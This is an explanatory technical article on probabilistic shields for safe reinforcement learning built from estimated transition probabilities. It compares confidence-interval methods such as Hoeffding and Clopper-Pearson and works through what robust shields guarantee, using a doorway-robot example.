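# Safety guarantees for reinforcement-learning shields built on estimated transition probabilities

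## What is a shield, and what must it know about its environment?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a reward. Over many attempts it settles on behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Some errors can do harm, as when a delivery drone tries out a turn and hits a building. A shield is a filter that restricts the agent to actions judged safe enough, both during and after learning.

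Judging an action requires knowing how likely the environment is to respond badly to it. In most applications these probabilities are unknown, so engineers have to estimate them from a finite number of observations. A guarantee based on these estimates can fail because the observations were unrepresentative, even if every later step of the calculation is correct. Researchers have only recently begun to build shields that account for this risk.

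### States, runs and violations

The usual model of such an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states with one starting state, a set of actions, and a probability distribution over next states for every state-action pair (a state and an action available in it). A transition consists of a state s, an action a and a possible next state s′, and P(s, a, s′) is its probability.

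Suppose a robot in a doorway can cross the room by a short route, on which it crashes with probability 0.02, or a long route, on which it crashes with probability 0.005. The model has three states (in the doorway, across the room, crashed) and two state-action pairs that matter, taking the short route from the doorway and taking the long one. Either pair can leave the robot across the room or crashed, so there are four transitions, with probabilities 0.98 and 0.02 for the short route and 0.995 and 0.005 for the long one.

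A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may be deterministic or randomised, and it may depend only on the current state or on the whole history so far. A run is the alternating sequence of states and actions that occurs when the agent follows a policy in the environment. Because the environment is random, the same policy can produce many different runs.

A specification separates acceptable runs from unacceptable ones. It is a *safety* specification if every unacceptable run breaks it at some definite point, after which no continuation can make the run acceptable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples: the water in a tank never falls below one litre, and a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds. The valve rule depends on the past, but one can add a small counter to the state and mark as unsafe any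 state where the valve has shut too early. With this standard trick, safety means never entering an unsafe state.

The violation probability of a policy is the probability that a run under it breaks the specification. A robot that always takes the short route has a violation probability of 0.02, and one that chooses its route by tossing a fair coin has 0.0125. The designer sets a violation bound p, the largest acceptable violation probability for a whole run. With p = 0.05, both routes are acceptable.

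The length of a run affects how strict a safety bound is. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in the review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an event with a tiny chance at every step will eventually happen if the run never ends, so a bound over an infinite run can be nearly as strict as requiring no violations at all. Designers therefore often consider the risk over only the next h steps, where h might be the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

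### Between agent and environment

Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning and described two places to put them. A preemptive shield (later called "pre-shielding") gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield ("post-shielding") replaces the agent's chosen action if it is unsafe. Könighofer and colleagues explain that pre-shielding is easy to use with learning algorithms that accept a set of forbidden actions as input, while post-shielding works with almost any algorithm but can confuse the learning, because the agent may credit a reward to an action that never took place. The safety calculation is the same for both.

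The 2017 shields of Alshiekh and colleagues need no transition probabilities. They treat the environment as an opponent in a game, free to choose any possible response, and permit an action only if the agent can then avoid unsafe states forever, whatever the opponent does. This requires only a coarse description of the environment, as long as it covers all possible behaviour. This standard is too strict for the doorway example, where a crash is possible on both routes, so neither is safe in this sense and no shield exists. The designer needs transition probabilities to specify that a risk of 0.02 is tolerable and a risk of 0.3 is not.

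### Shields computed from a known model

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compute the risk of every action in every state, which is the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. This is a routine task for a model checker, a program that calculates exactly how likely an MDP is to satisfy a specification. The shield permits an action if its risk, multiplied by a strictness setting between 0 and 1, is no more than the risk of the safest action in that state. In the doorway, the short route has a risk of 0.02 and the safest action has a risk of 0.005, so the shield permits the short route at any strictness up to 0.25.

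A relative rule of this kind always leaves the agent at least one permitted action, even when every option is bad. However, it doesn't bound the risk over the whole run, and Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices may still violate the specification with high probability. In their tests on the arcade game PAC-MAN, with a horizon of ten steps, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84% on a small board with one ghost. On the largest board, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to avoid being surrounded.

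A bound on the whole run needs some bookkeeping. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, first compute β(s), the smallest probability of reaching an unsafe state from state s. It equals 1 in unsafe states, and elsewhere it satisfies

β(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) β(s′), summed over the next states s′.

The usual way to solve this equation starts from zero and raises the values with each iteration, so stopping early understates the risk. Because the shield needs values at least as large as the true ones, the method uses a variant that also approaches the true values from above.

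The second ingredient is a risk budget, called the safety level, which starts at p. With each action, the agent assigns a new level to every possible next state. The average of the new levels, weighted by the transition probabilities, may not exceed the current level, and no state may receive less than its β. In the doorway the robot starts with 0.05. The crash state must receive 1, so the short route uses 0.02, and the state behind the doorway can receive at most (0.05 − 0.02)/0.98, or about 0.031. If two more such doorways follow, the robot can take the short route again at the second and arrive at the third with about 0.011. A third short route would use 0.02, so there the robot must either take the long route or randomise, choosing the short one with probability at most 0.39. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that follows these rules and depends only on the current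 state and its safety level reaches an unsafe state with probability at most p.

The proof applies only to the MDP used to compute β. Könighofer and colleagues make the general point that the guarantees are "always relative to the world model". If the true risk of the short route is 0.04 but the model uses 0.02, the arithmetic above stays the same, while three doorways become more dangerous than the budget allows.

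The model need only cover what bears on safety. In PAC-MAN, the positions of the coins affect the score but not the ghosts, and by leaving out such details Jansen and colleagues cut one model from roughly 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². The reduced model still needs transition probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call knowing them a strong assumption, and add that most work on shielding makes it. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call it generally unrealistic.

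### Why counting is not enough

The obvious substitute for a known probability is a frequency, found by trying an action N times, counting how often each next state follows, and dividing by N. Jansen and colleagues built their model of the ghosts in essentially this way, from observed moves in small practice mazes, and then treated the estimates as exact.

Suppose that the room has a third way across, a gap between two shelves, where the true crash probability is 0.1, twice what p allows. Engineers send the robot through it 20 times. The chance of no crashes is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and the estimated risk would then be zero. A single crash gives an estimate of 1/20 = 0.05, which still meets the bound. The chance of at most one crash is about 39%, and in all of those cases a shield that relies on the observed frequency lets the robot through the gap.

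The problem gets worse with many actions, because a safety calculation selects the action with the lowest estimated risk and so tends to select one whose risk is underestimated by chance. With ten such gaps, there is about a 73% chance that at least one shows no crashes in 20 trials. The shield can also make the opposite error and block the harmless short route, because 20 trials of that route produce two or more crashes about 6% of the time.

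In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) used simulations to compare a shield built from observed frequencies alone with shields that allow for estimation error. They tested two variants of each of three environments, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair. With small and moderate samples, the frequency-based shield often earned good rewards but missed the required level of safety, which the other shields met. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so a single violation gave a rate of almost 7%. Because this measurement is so coarse, the binomial arithmetic is a stronger reason to distrust observed frequencies than these results are.

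### Intervals in place of numbers

The remedy is to carry the uncertainty into the model. In an interval MDP, every transition has a range of possible probabilities instead of a single number, and the model stands for all ordinary MDPs whose probabilities lie within those ranges and sum to 1 for each state-action pair. An interval MDP is one kind of robust MDP, in which each state-action pair has a set of possible distributions of any shape. (One could instead limit the total distance from the estimated distribution; intervals are popular partly because worst cases are easy to compute on them.)

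Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2026) describe a robust MDP as a game in which the agent picks actions and an adversary picks the least favourable distribution that the sets permit. If a policy keeps the violation probability at or below p against every choice of the adversary, and the true probabilities are among those choices, then the policy also keeps it at or below p in the true MDP. The shield's designer does not need to know which member of the set is the true one.

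This caution blocks some good actions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot et al., 2026) considers an action with a risk between 10% and 30% in an application that tolerates 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action. An optimistic shield uses the 10% figure and permits it, which helps exploration, but the argument in the last paragraph no longer applies. In the doorway example, if samples place the risk of the short route between 0.005 and 0.06, a robust shield blocks it, although its true risk is 0.02. More samples narrow the interval until the shield permits the route.

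### Where the samples come from

How engineers can get more samples depends on their access to the environment. The most convenient case is a simulator that they can set to any state, where they can try any action as often as they like. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume such a simulator in the 2026 paper. In the doorway example, engineers could simulate, say, 500 crossings by each route without damaging any robots.

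Brorholt and colleagues assume less, because their agent can only run episodes from the starting state, as a robot in a real building must. How often it samples a state-action pair therefore depends on how often its own behaviour leads there. Any safety violations during data collection really happen, and a shield that blocks the short route also prevents the agent from collecting observations that might show the route is safe.

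Galesloot and colleagues work with a fixed dataset, a log of runs produced by an earlier policy. Nobody gets hurt while the new policy is being developed, but no new data can be collected either. If the log contains 900 crossings by the long route and 12 by the short one, the new policy has to be developed with only those 12 examples of the short route.

Knowing the graph of the MDP, that is, which transitions exist, is separate from knowing the transition probabilities. Galesloot et al. and Brorholt et al. assume that the graph is known and only the probabilities are missing. In the doorway example, this means knowing in advance that each route can only end in a crash or on the far side.

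Without the graph, no number of samples can rule out a transition that has not yet occurred, because it may just be rare. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2026) test both known and unknown graphs. For the unknown graph, they make the common assumption that every existing transition has at least some minimum probability p_min. Once the lower ends of the intervals for the observed next states sum to more than 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is less than p_min, which is too little for another transition. This approach requires someone to supply p_min instead of the graph.

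### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

Even a well-made interval can miss the true probability, because it is estimated from random samples. The error probability δ is the permitted chance that at least one interval in the model misses, and 1 − δ is the confidence. The typical guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − δ, the violation probability is at most p. For the doorway, let δ = 0.1 and p = 0.05.

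The bound p concerns chance in the environment during a run, while the error probability δ concerns chance in the samples used to build the shield. If a thousand teams each collected their own samples and built their own shield, on average at most 100 would have a false interval somewhere. Each of the other teams would have a robot that crashes on at most 5% of its crossings in the long run. The guarantee would not cover the teams with a false interval. Their robots would still be safe enough if they could choose only between the short and long routes, because neither route's risk exceeds 0.02, but they might not be if the model also included the gap between the shelves.

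If unlucky samples give a team a false interval, the interval also stays false on every crossing until the team collects new data, even though each crossing is a fresh draw from the environment. Averaged over luck in both the samples and the crossing, the chance that a newly built robot crashes on its first crossing is at most δ + (1 − δ)p, or 0.145 when δ = 0.1 and p = 0.05. Lowering p to 0.001 without changing δ reduces this bound only to about 0.101, so a very small p is less reassuring when δ is large.

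The symbol δ is easy to misread because its meaning varies between papers. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2026) use it for the confidence itself, so their δ = 0.95 corresponds to an error probability of 0.05. In the PAC-MAN work of Jansen and colleagues, δ is the strictness of the shield and is unrelated to sampling.

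## How do counted transitions become probability intervals?

If an engineer tries an action N times and sees a particular next state k times, the frequency k/N estimates the true probability P of that transition. To turn this estimate into an interval, the engineer needs a lower and an upper bound on P, and must choose δ_T, the permitted chance that the interval misses P. This is a small share of δ, the error probability for the whole model.

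Each of the N trials either ends in that next state or doesn't, so the count k follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) surveys methods for turning such counts into intervals in statistical model checking, which analyses systems by simulating them. The paper requires the interval to contain P with probability at least 1 − δ_T whatever the value of P, and several textbook methods don't meet this requirement.

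The Wald interval, probably the most familiar of these, extends a multiple of the estimated standard deviation, √((k/N)(1 − k/N)/N), on either side of k/N. If the robot gets through the gap between the shelves 20 times without a crash, the estimated deviation is zero and the interval shrinks to the point 0. The Wald interval therefore misses the true crash probability in at least 12% of datasets, whatever confidence level the engineer chose.

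### Hoeffding's inequality

Wassily Hoeffding published a bound in 1963 on how far a frequency strays from the true probability. For N independent trials,

Pr(|k/N − P| ≥ c) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nc²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ_T and solving for c gives the half-width

c = √( ln(2/δ_T) / (2N) ).

The interval runs from k/N − c to k/N + c, cut off at 0 and 1. Meggendorfer and colleagues give the example of a die that doesn't show a certain face in five throws. With δ_T = 0.1, the interval for that face's probability is 0 to 0.55. Halving the width takes four times as many samples, but reducing δ_T takes relatively few more, because δ_T appears only inside a logarithm.

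The half-width doesn't depend on k, so it has to be large enough for P = 1/2, where frequencies fluctuate most. This makes it much too large for rare events. Over 500 crossings by the short route, the crash frequency has a standard deviation of about 0.006, compared with 0.022 for the frequency of heads in 500 tosses of a fair coin. Hoeffding's inequality gives both the same half-width. This is a drawback for shields because acceptable actions have small crash probabilities.

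### The Clopper-Pearson interval

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson worked directly with the binomial distribution in 1934. The upper end of their interval is the largest P for which k or fewer occurrences would still have a probability of at least δ_T/2. The lower end is the smallest P for which k or more occurrences would have at least that probability. Both ends are quantiles of the beta distribution, a two-parameter family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1:

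- lower end = the δ_T/2 quantile of Beta(k, N − k + 1), or 0 if k = 0
- upper end = the 1 − δ_T/2 quantile of Beta(k + 1, N − k), or 1 if k = N

Standard statistical software computes these quantiles. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use this interval for their 2026 shields.

The interval misses the true P with probability at most δ_T, because each end is on the wrong side of P with probability under δ_T/2. The upper end falls below P only if k or fewer occurrences had a probability under δ_T/2. These values of k form the bottom tail of the binomial distribution, and their total probability is under δ_T/2. The same argument applies to the lower end and the top tail.

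If k = 0, the upper end solves (1 − P)^N = δ_T/2, so it equals 1 − (δ_T/2)^(1/N). For the die, this gives 0.45 instead of Hoeffding's 0.55. Statisticians often call the method "exact", a name that Meggendorfer and colleagues find slightly misleading. Because k is a whole number, the tails rarely add up to exactly δ_T, and the chance that the interval misses the true probability is usually smaller than δ_T.

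### One error probability for many intervals

The guarantee requires all the intervals in the model to be correct at the same time. The usual way to achieve this is to give each of the n transitions an equal share of the error probability, δ_T = δ/n. Let M₁, …, Mₙ be the events that the individual intervals miss. Then

Pr(M₁ or … or Mₙ) ≤ Pr(M₁) + … + Pr(Mₙ) ≤ n · δ/n = δ.

The first step is to apply the union bound. The probability that at least one interval misses its true transition probability is at most the sum of the individual miss probabilities, because the sum counts every dataset with a miss at least once and counts a dataset with several misses several times. If each of the n intervals misses with probability at most δ/n, all n hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The intervals can have unequal shares of δ, as long as the shares sum to δ.

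This proof does not require the misses to be independent, which is useful because the transitions of one state-action pair share their samples. A robot that crashed unusually often, for example, must have crossed safely unusually rarely. If engineers sample each state-action pair a fixed number of times in a simulator, the estimates for different pairs are independent, and the engineers can multiply probabilities instead of adding them. With two pairs and δ = 0.1, each pair is then allowed a miss probability of 1 − √0.9, or about 0.0513, instead of the union bound's 0.05. Meggendorfer and colleagues found that this refinement cut the number of samples by about 1%.

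Equal splitting widens the intervals only slowly as the model grows, because Hoeffding's half-width depends on the logarithm of the number of transitions. Going from four transitions to four million roughly doubles the half-width at a given N. Keeping the original width takes about four times as many samples of each pair.

### The doorway after 500 crossings

In the doorway example, δ = 0.1 and there are four transitions, so δ_T = 0.025. Suppose engineers simulate 500 crossings by each route and see about as many crashes as expected. On the short route they see 10, which matches the true rate of 0.02 exactly. On the long route the expected number is 2.5, and they see 3.

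Hoeffding's half-width is √(ln 80 / 1000), or about 0.066. The crash probability could then be as high as 0.086 on the short route and 0.072 on the long one. Both exceed the violation bound p = 0.05, so the shield has to block both routes and the robot stays in the doorway.

The Clopper-Pearson interval for the short route runs from about 0.009 to 0.039, and the upper end for the long route is about 0.019. The shield permits both routes. The engineers have changed only the formula, not the data or the confidence level. With Hoeffding's inequality, they would need about 2,450 crossings at the same crash rate before the shield permitted the short route, whereas 300 crossings with 6 crashes are enough with Clopper-Pearson.

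Each route has only two outcomes, so an interval for the crash probability also determines the interval for a safe crossing, and either both intervals contain their true probabilities or neither does. Two intervals, one per route, are therefore enough, and δ_T rises to 0.05. Hoeffding's half-width falls only to 0.061, so the shield still blocks both routes.

### How much the better methods save

Meggendorfer and colleagues measured the savings on eight models from a standard benchmark collection and on a model of a Mars rover. They calculated how many samples each method needs to estimate every transition to a given precision, and compared this with the number needed using Hoeffding's inequality and an equal split. The table shows the factor by which each change reduced the number of samples, with δ = 0.1.

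| Change | Average factor | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson instead of Hoeffding | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| One estimate for pairs with two next states | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Merging chains of states | 1.23 | 2.01 |
| All improvements that ignore the specification | 1.75 | 3.09 |
| Also using the specification | 90.59 | 1,578.88 |

The factor of 1.28 is small compared with the saving in the doorway example, where Clopper-Pearson needed about an eighth of the samples. This is because Meggendorfer and colleagues planned for the worst case, a frequency of 1/2, where Hoeffding's inequality performs best. They note that Clopper-Pearson does especially well near 0 and 1, where crash probabilities usually lie.

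In the worst case, the advantage over Hoeffding also shrinks as models grow. At high precision, Hoeffding needs about 2 ln(2/δ_T)/z² times as many samples, where z is the 1 − δ_T/2 quantile of the standard normal distribution. This factor is about 2.2 for δ_T = 0.1 and 1.4 for δ_T = 0.001, and it tends to 1 as δ_T goes to zero.

The largest savings came from leaving out transitions whose probabilities don't affect the answer. If every path from a state leads to the target, for example, the probability of each path is irrelevant. A second test computed the probability of one specified event per model and measured how much of a dataset the improved methods needed to match the baseline's precision. The savings ranged from a factor of 2 to a factor of 134. For a crash in a PAC-MAN model, the improved methods needed 99 samples to match the precision the baseline reached with 1,560, but the resulting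 interval was still about 0.17 wide, far too coarse to check a bound of 0.05.

Only some of this applies to shields. Meggendorfer and colleagues want one number for the starting state, so they can merge several steps into one. A shield's designer needs the risk of each action wherever the agent has a choice, and so can't merge those states. The designer can still ignore parts of the model that cannot lead to an unsafe state.

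Meggendorfer and colleagues also recommend the Wilson score interval with a continuity correction, a formula based on the normal distribution. It saved about as many samples as Clopper-Pearson, and they list it among the methods with guaranteed coverage. Direct calculation shows that this guarantee fails for very rare transitions. With N = 500 and δ_T = 0.001, a single occurrence gives a lower end of about 0.000042. If the true probability is 0.00004, about 2% of datasets contain at least one occurrence, and in all of them the interval lies entirely above the true probability, so the miss rate exceeds the permitted 0.1%. Clopper-Pearson avoids this problem because its lower end for a single occurrence is about 0.000001. It is therefore the better choice for a shield that is supposed to come with a proof.

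### A ball around the whole distribution

Instead of treating each transition separately, one can estimate the whole distribution of a state-action pair at once. The L1 distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. An L1 ball contains every distribution within a certain distance of the observed frequencies. For a pair with m possible next states and an error probability δ_P for the pair as a whole, the radius is

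√( 2 (ln(2^m − 2) − ln δ_P) / N ).

Several well-known reinforcement-learning algorithms use these L1 balls. With two next states, the L1 distance is twice the error in either probability, and the formula reduces to Hoeffding's inequality. In the doorway example, the half-width is therefore 0.061, the same as before, and the shield blocks both routes.

The radius grows with the number of next states, m, because it depends on 2^m. Suppose an action has 20 possible next states, each of which occurred 25 times in 500 trials, and let δ_P = 0.05. The ball has a radius of 0.26, so an adversary can move 0.13 of the probability between states. If only one of the 20 states is unsafe, its probability could be as high as 0.18. Separate intervals with δ_T = 0.05/20 limit it to 0.13 with Hoeffding and 0.09 with Clopper-Pearson.

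However, if ten of the 20 states are unsafe, the ball gives the tighter bound. It limits their total probability to 0.63. Separate Clopper-Pearson intervals allow about 0.75, because the adversary can raise all ten probabilities at once, and Hoeffding's intervals don't exclude a total of 1. Meggendorfer and colleagues prefer separate intervals, and cite earlier work showing that L1 balls scale poorly with the number of next states. Their advice is good when few outcomes are dangerous or when engineers can rewrite the model so that every action has two outcomes, but it doesn't hold in general.

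### Transitions that have not occurred

For a transition that has not occurred, the upper end of the interval is 1 − (δ_T/2)^(1/N), which shrinks as N grows but never reaches zero. A small upper end may be good enough if the unseen transition leads straight to a crash. But when the graph is unknown, the shield's designer has to allow for unseen transitions from every state to every other, and these risks add up over a long run.

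Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, distinguish two kinds of prior knowledge that help. In their grey-box setting, the algorithm knows how many next states each state-action pair has. This is slightly less than the full graph, but once that many different next states have occurred, there can't be any others. In their black-box setting, it knows only the minimum probability p_min. The list of next states is then complete, as before, once the lower ends of their intervals sum to more than 1 − p_min. (Meggendorfer and colleagues print the condition as a sum greater than p_min, which must be a slip. With p_min = 0.01, one next state with a lower end of 0.02 would satisfy it.)

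Suppose all N trials of an action end in the same next state, with p_min = 0.01 and δ_T = 0.001. The Clopper-Pearson lower end is (δ_T/2)^(1/N), and it has to exceed 0.99. This requires

N > ln(0.0005) / ln(0.99) ≈ 756.3,

so 757 trials are enough. Hoeffding's inequality would require more than 38,000, because its half-width must fall below 0.01 even though the outcome never varied.

Actions with several outcomes need more trials. With two observed next states, the lower ends of the intervals sum to 1 minus the width of either interval, so the width has to fall below p_min. If the outcomes have frequencies of 0.98 and 0.02, as on the short route, this takes about 8,700 trials. An unknown graph also leaves a smaller share of the error probability δ for each transition, because Hamel-De le Court and colleagues divide δ among as many as |S|²·|A| conceivable transitions, where |S| is the number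 of states and |A| the number of actions. In the doorway example, that means 18 shares instead of 4.

Ashok and colleagues consider p_min a relatively light assumption, pointing out that chemists typically know limits on reaction rates and that one can read p_min off the description of a model written in a formal modelling language. A robot in a real building has no such description. If someone sets p_min to 0.01 but the floor gives way with probability 0.001, there is a 47% chance that it never gives way in 757 trials, and the procedure then declares it safe. The error probability δ doesn't cover this mistake, since the intervals for the observed transitions may all be correct.

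A known graph specifies which transitions exist, but their probabilities may still be very small. Brorholt et al. and Galesloot et al. both raise the lower end of every interval to at least 10⁻⁸ so that no existing transition disappears from the model. Strictly speaking, this lower bound is also a p_min, although a much more cautious one.

### Linearly updating intervals

Intervals with guaranteed coverage need a lot of data, and some researchers prefer narrower ones without a guarantee. In 2022, Suilen, Simão and colleagues proposed linearly updating intervals for learning MDPs, and Brorholt and colleagues use them by default in their adaptive shields.

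The method starts from a prior interval for each transition and two prior strengths, which Brorholt and colleagues set to 5 and 10. The strengths act like a number of imaginary earlier trials. After N real trials with k occurrences, each end of the interval moves to

(strength × old end + k) / (strength + N).

The method uses the larger strength if the observed frequencies agree with the current intervals, and the smaller one if they conflict, so that conflicting data count for more. Both strengths then increase by N before the next update.

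An interval that initially covers almost the whole range from 0 to 1 narrows to between 10/510 and 20/510, or 0.0196 to 0.0392, after 10 crashes in 500 crossings. Its upper end happens to match Clopper-Pearson's, so the shield would again permit the short route. Its lower end is more than twice Clopper-Pearson's, and with 11 crashes instead of 10 it would exceed the true value of 0.02. With 500 crossings, the interval contains the true value in only about 58% of datasets.

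More data make the interval less likely to contain the true probability. Its width is 10/(N + 10), which shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the random error of the frequency shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. After a single update with 50,000 crossings, the interval contains the true crash probability about 13% of the time. In about 38% of datasets it lies entirely below the true probability, which is the dangerous direction. The errors are tiny in absolute terms by then, and Brorholt and colleagues are right that the method converges to the true probabilities in the limit. But it does not support a statement of the form "with confidence 1 − δ", as both they and Meggendorfer and colleagues acknowledge. The method is attractive for a practical reason: in the experiments of Brorholt and colleagues, shields built on Hoeffding intervals sometimes failed to reach a useful precision.

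### Where to centre a Hoeffding interval

The Hoeffding intervals in the two 2026 papers by Brorholt and colleagues and by Galesloot and colleagues differ from the textbook version in one respect. They are centred on a smoothed estimate instead of the frequency k/N. For a pair with m possible next states and a prior weight w, the estimate is

(k + w − 1) / (N + m(w − 1)),

as if each next state had already occurred w − 1 times. Smoothing avoids estimates of exactly zero when data are scarce. It also pulls every estimate towards 1/m.

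Hoeffding's inequality bounds the distance between P and k/N, so the usual proof doesn't apply to an interval centred on the smoothed estimate. Coverage can be zero. Suppose w = 10, there are four possible next states, N = 36, δ_T = 0.001, and one next state has a true probability of 0.97. Even if all 36 trials end there, the smoothed estimate is only 45/72 = 0.625. The half-width is 0.325, so the interval reaches at most 0.95 and excludes the true probability for every possible dataset.

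Galesloot and colleagues use smoothing weights between 2 and 10 and state that the true MDP lies within their intervals with probability at least 1 − δ. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound don't establish this for intervals centred on smoothed estimates. When the only unsafe outcome is rare, smoothing overstates its probability and makes the shield more cautious. In the doorway, a weight of 10 would move the estimate for the short route from 0.02 to 0.037. Smoothing understates the danger when unsafe outcomes are more common than they would be if all next states were equally likely. Smoothing matters less with more data, because the shift in the estimate shrinks faster than the interval's half-width.

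One easy repair is to centre the interval on k/N. Another is to keep the smoothed estimate as the centre and add its distance from k/N to the half-width. This works because the smoothed estimate is at most that much farther from P than k/N is.

Anyone who programs these intervals should also check that the half-width includes the square root, as in the formula of Galesloot and colleagues. The estimator of Brorholt and colleagues uses the same inequality and also needs the root. Without it, the half-width for 500 crossings would be 0.0044 instead of 0.066. The shield would permit both routes, even though the interval for the short route would miss the true crash probability in about 42% of datasets.

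## Which actions does a shield built on intervals permit, and what does it promise?

Once every transition has an interval, the shield's designer has to turn all the intervals into a decision about each action. The calculation is the one for a known model with a single change: each action now has a range of possible averages over its next states, and a robust shield uses the highest. Let β(s) now stand for the smallest worst-case probability of reaching an unsafe state from s. It still equals 1 in unsafe states, and elsewhere it satisfies the robust Bellman equation,

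β(s) = min over actions a of max over P of Σ P(s, a, s′) β(s′),

where P ranges over all distributions that respect the intervals of the pair (s, a) and sum to 1.

The usual solution method is robust value iteration. It starts from a guess for β, applies the right-hand side of the equation to every state, and repeats until the values converge. Galesloot and colleagues note that the widely used model checkers PRISM and Storm have built-in support for these worst-case calculations.

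### The worst case for one action

Each iteration must find the worst distribution for every state-action pair, which is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose a robot on a raised walkway takes a step after which it has crashed, is at the edge of the walkway, or has reached the goal. Suppose also that from the edge, even the safest behaviour leads to a crash with probability 0.2.

| Next state | Interval | β |
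|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0.01 to 0.10 | 1 |
| Edge | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Goal | 0.6 to 0.85 | 0 |

First give every next state the lower end of its interval. That uses up 0.71 of the probability and leaves 0.29. The adversary gives as much of this as possible to the most dangerous state, so the crash rises by 0.09 to its upper end of 0.10. The remaining 0.20 goes to the edge, which reaches 0.30, and the goal stays at 0.60. The worst-case risk of the step is

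0.10 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.2 + 0.60 × 0 = 0.16.

No permitted distribution gives a higher value, because moving probability from a more dangerous state to a less dangerous one cannot raise the average. Filling the states in the opposite order gives the most favourable distribution (0.01, 0.14 and 0.85), with a risk of 0.038.

Because probabilities must sum to 1, the worst case can be milder than it would be if the upper ends were the only limits. If the lower end for the goal were 0.65 instead of 0.6, only 0.25 would be left for the edge, and the risk would fall to 0.15.

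The adversary makes this choice separately for every state-action pair, although the true probabilities may be linked. For instance, a wet floor would make both routes from the doorway more dangerous, but the intervals also allow one route to be wet and the other dry. Ignoring such links can make the shield more cautious than necessary, but it doesn't make it unsafe. Ignoring them also keeps the calculation manageable. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that when the sets of distributions may depend on each other across states, finding the best robust policy is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

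### Why the computed risk is an upper bound

Let B be the operation that applies the right-hand side of the robust Bellman equation to a list of values, one for each state, keeping the value 1 in unsafe states. Let B* be the same operation with the true probabilities. If the true distributions lie within the intervals, then B*(x) ≤ B(x) for every list x, because B takes the maximum over a set that includes the true distributions. Both operations also preserve order, since raising values in x never lowers the result.

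Now take any list β between 0 and 1 with B(β) ≤ β. It follows that

B*(β) ≤ B(β) ≤ β.

The true risks are the limit of applying B* repeatedly to the list that is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. That list is at most β in every state. Each application of B* gives a list that is at most B*(β), and therefore at most β, so the limit is at most β too. The computed risk is therefore at least as high as the true one.

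The argument works for any list β that satisfies B(β) ≤ β, even if β doesn't solve the equation exactly. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call such a list inductive. Anyone can check this by applying B once, without trusting the program that produced the list. A list with the value 1 everywhere passes the check but is useless, because every action then counts as certain to fail. An iteration that starts at zero and stops too early produces values that don't pass.

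Starting from 1 instead also has a problem. If the robot can wait in the doorway forever, waiting is perfectly safe, and β should be 0 there. But for waiting, the equation only sets the doorway's value equal to itself, so an iteration that starts from 1 can never bring it down to 0. Solvers therefore have to find and handle such loops before they start iterating.

The proof assumes only that all the intervals are correct, which has probability at least 1 − δ. With at least that probability, the computed values therefore bound the true risks of all states and actions simultaneously. Galesloot and colleagues state their version of the result for one state at a time, but their proof also gives the simultaneous version. Computing a shield from the intervals therefore doesn't lower the confidence, however many states the shield covers.

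### A threshold for each action

The shield of Galesloot and colleagues permits an action if its worst-case probability of a violation is below the action threshold θ. This probability assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible after taking the action. The step on the walkway has a worst-case risk of 0.16, so the shield permits it at θ = 0.2 and blocks it at θ = 0.1.

The specification requires the agent to reach a target before it enters any unsafe state, so a run that never reaches the target counts as a violation even if it stays safe. The same method works for specifications that only require the agent to avoid unsafe states.

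Theorem 1 in the paper assumes that every state has at least one action below the threshold. Under this assumption, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action the shield permits has a true risk of at most θ. This follows immediately from the bound proved above.

An action's risk is calculated on the assumption that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards, but this shield doesn't make it do so. For example, suppose a robot moves down a corridor with twenty doorways, and at each one it can take a shortcut with a crash probability of 0.05 or a detour with no risk. A shortcut followed only by detours has a risk of 0.05, so a shield with θ = 0.06 permits the shortcut at every doorway. A robot that takes all twenty shortcuts gets through with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so it crashes in about 64% of runs.

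This also happens when all the probabilities are known exactly, so the intervals don't cause it. Galesloot and colleagues call a policy θ-safe if it uses only permitted actions, so the robot that crashes in 64% of its runs follows a θ-safe policy. The theorem is correct, but the name makes it easy to confuse θ with the violation bound p.

If the number of choices is limited, θ also gives a bound for the whole run. The probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step is never more than the action's risk, so a run with n choices enters an unsafe state with probability at most 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ. To keep this bound below 0.05 over twenty choices, θ would have to be about 0.0026. The shield would then block the short route from the original doorway, whose true risk is 0.02, at every sample size. If the run has no fixed length, the bound tends to 1 as the number of choices grows.

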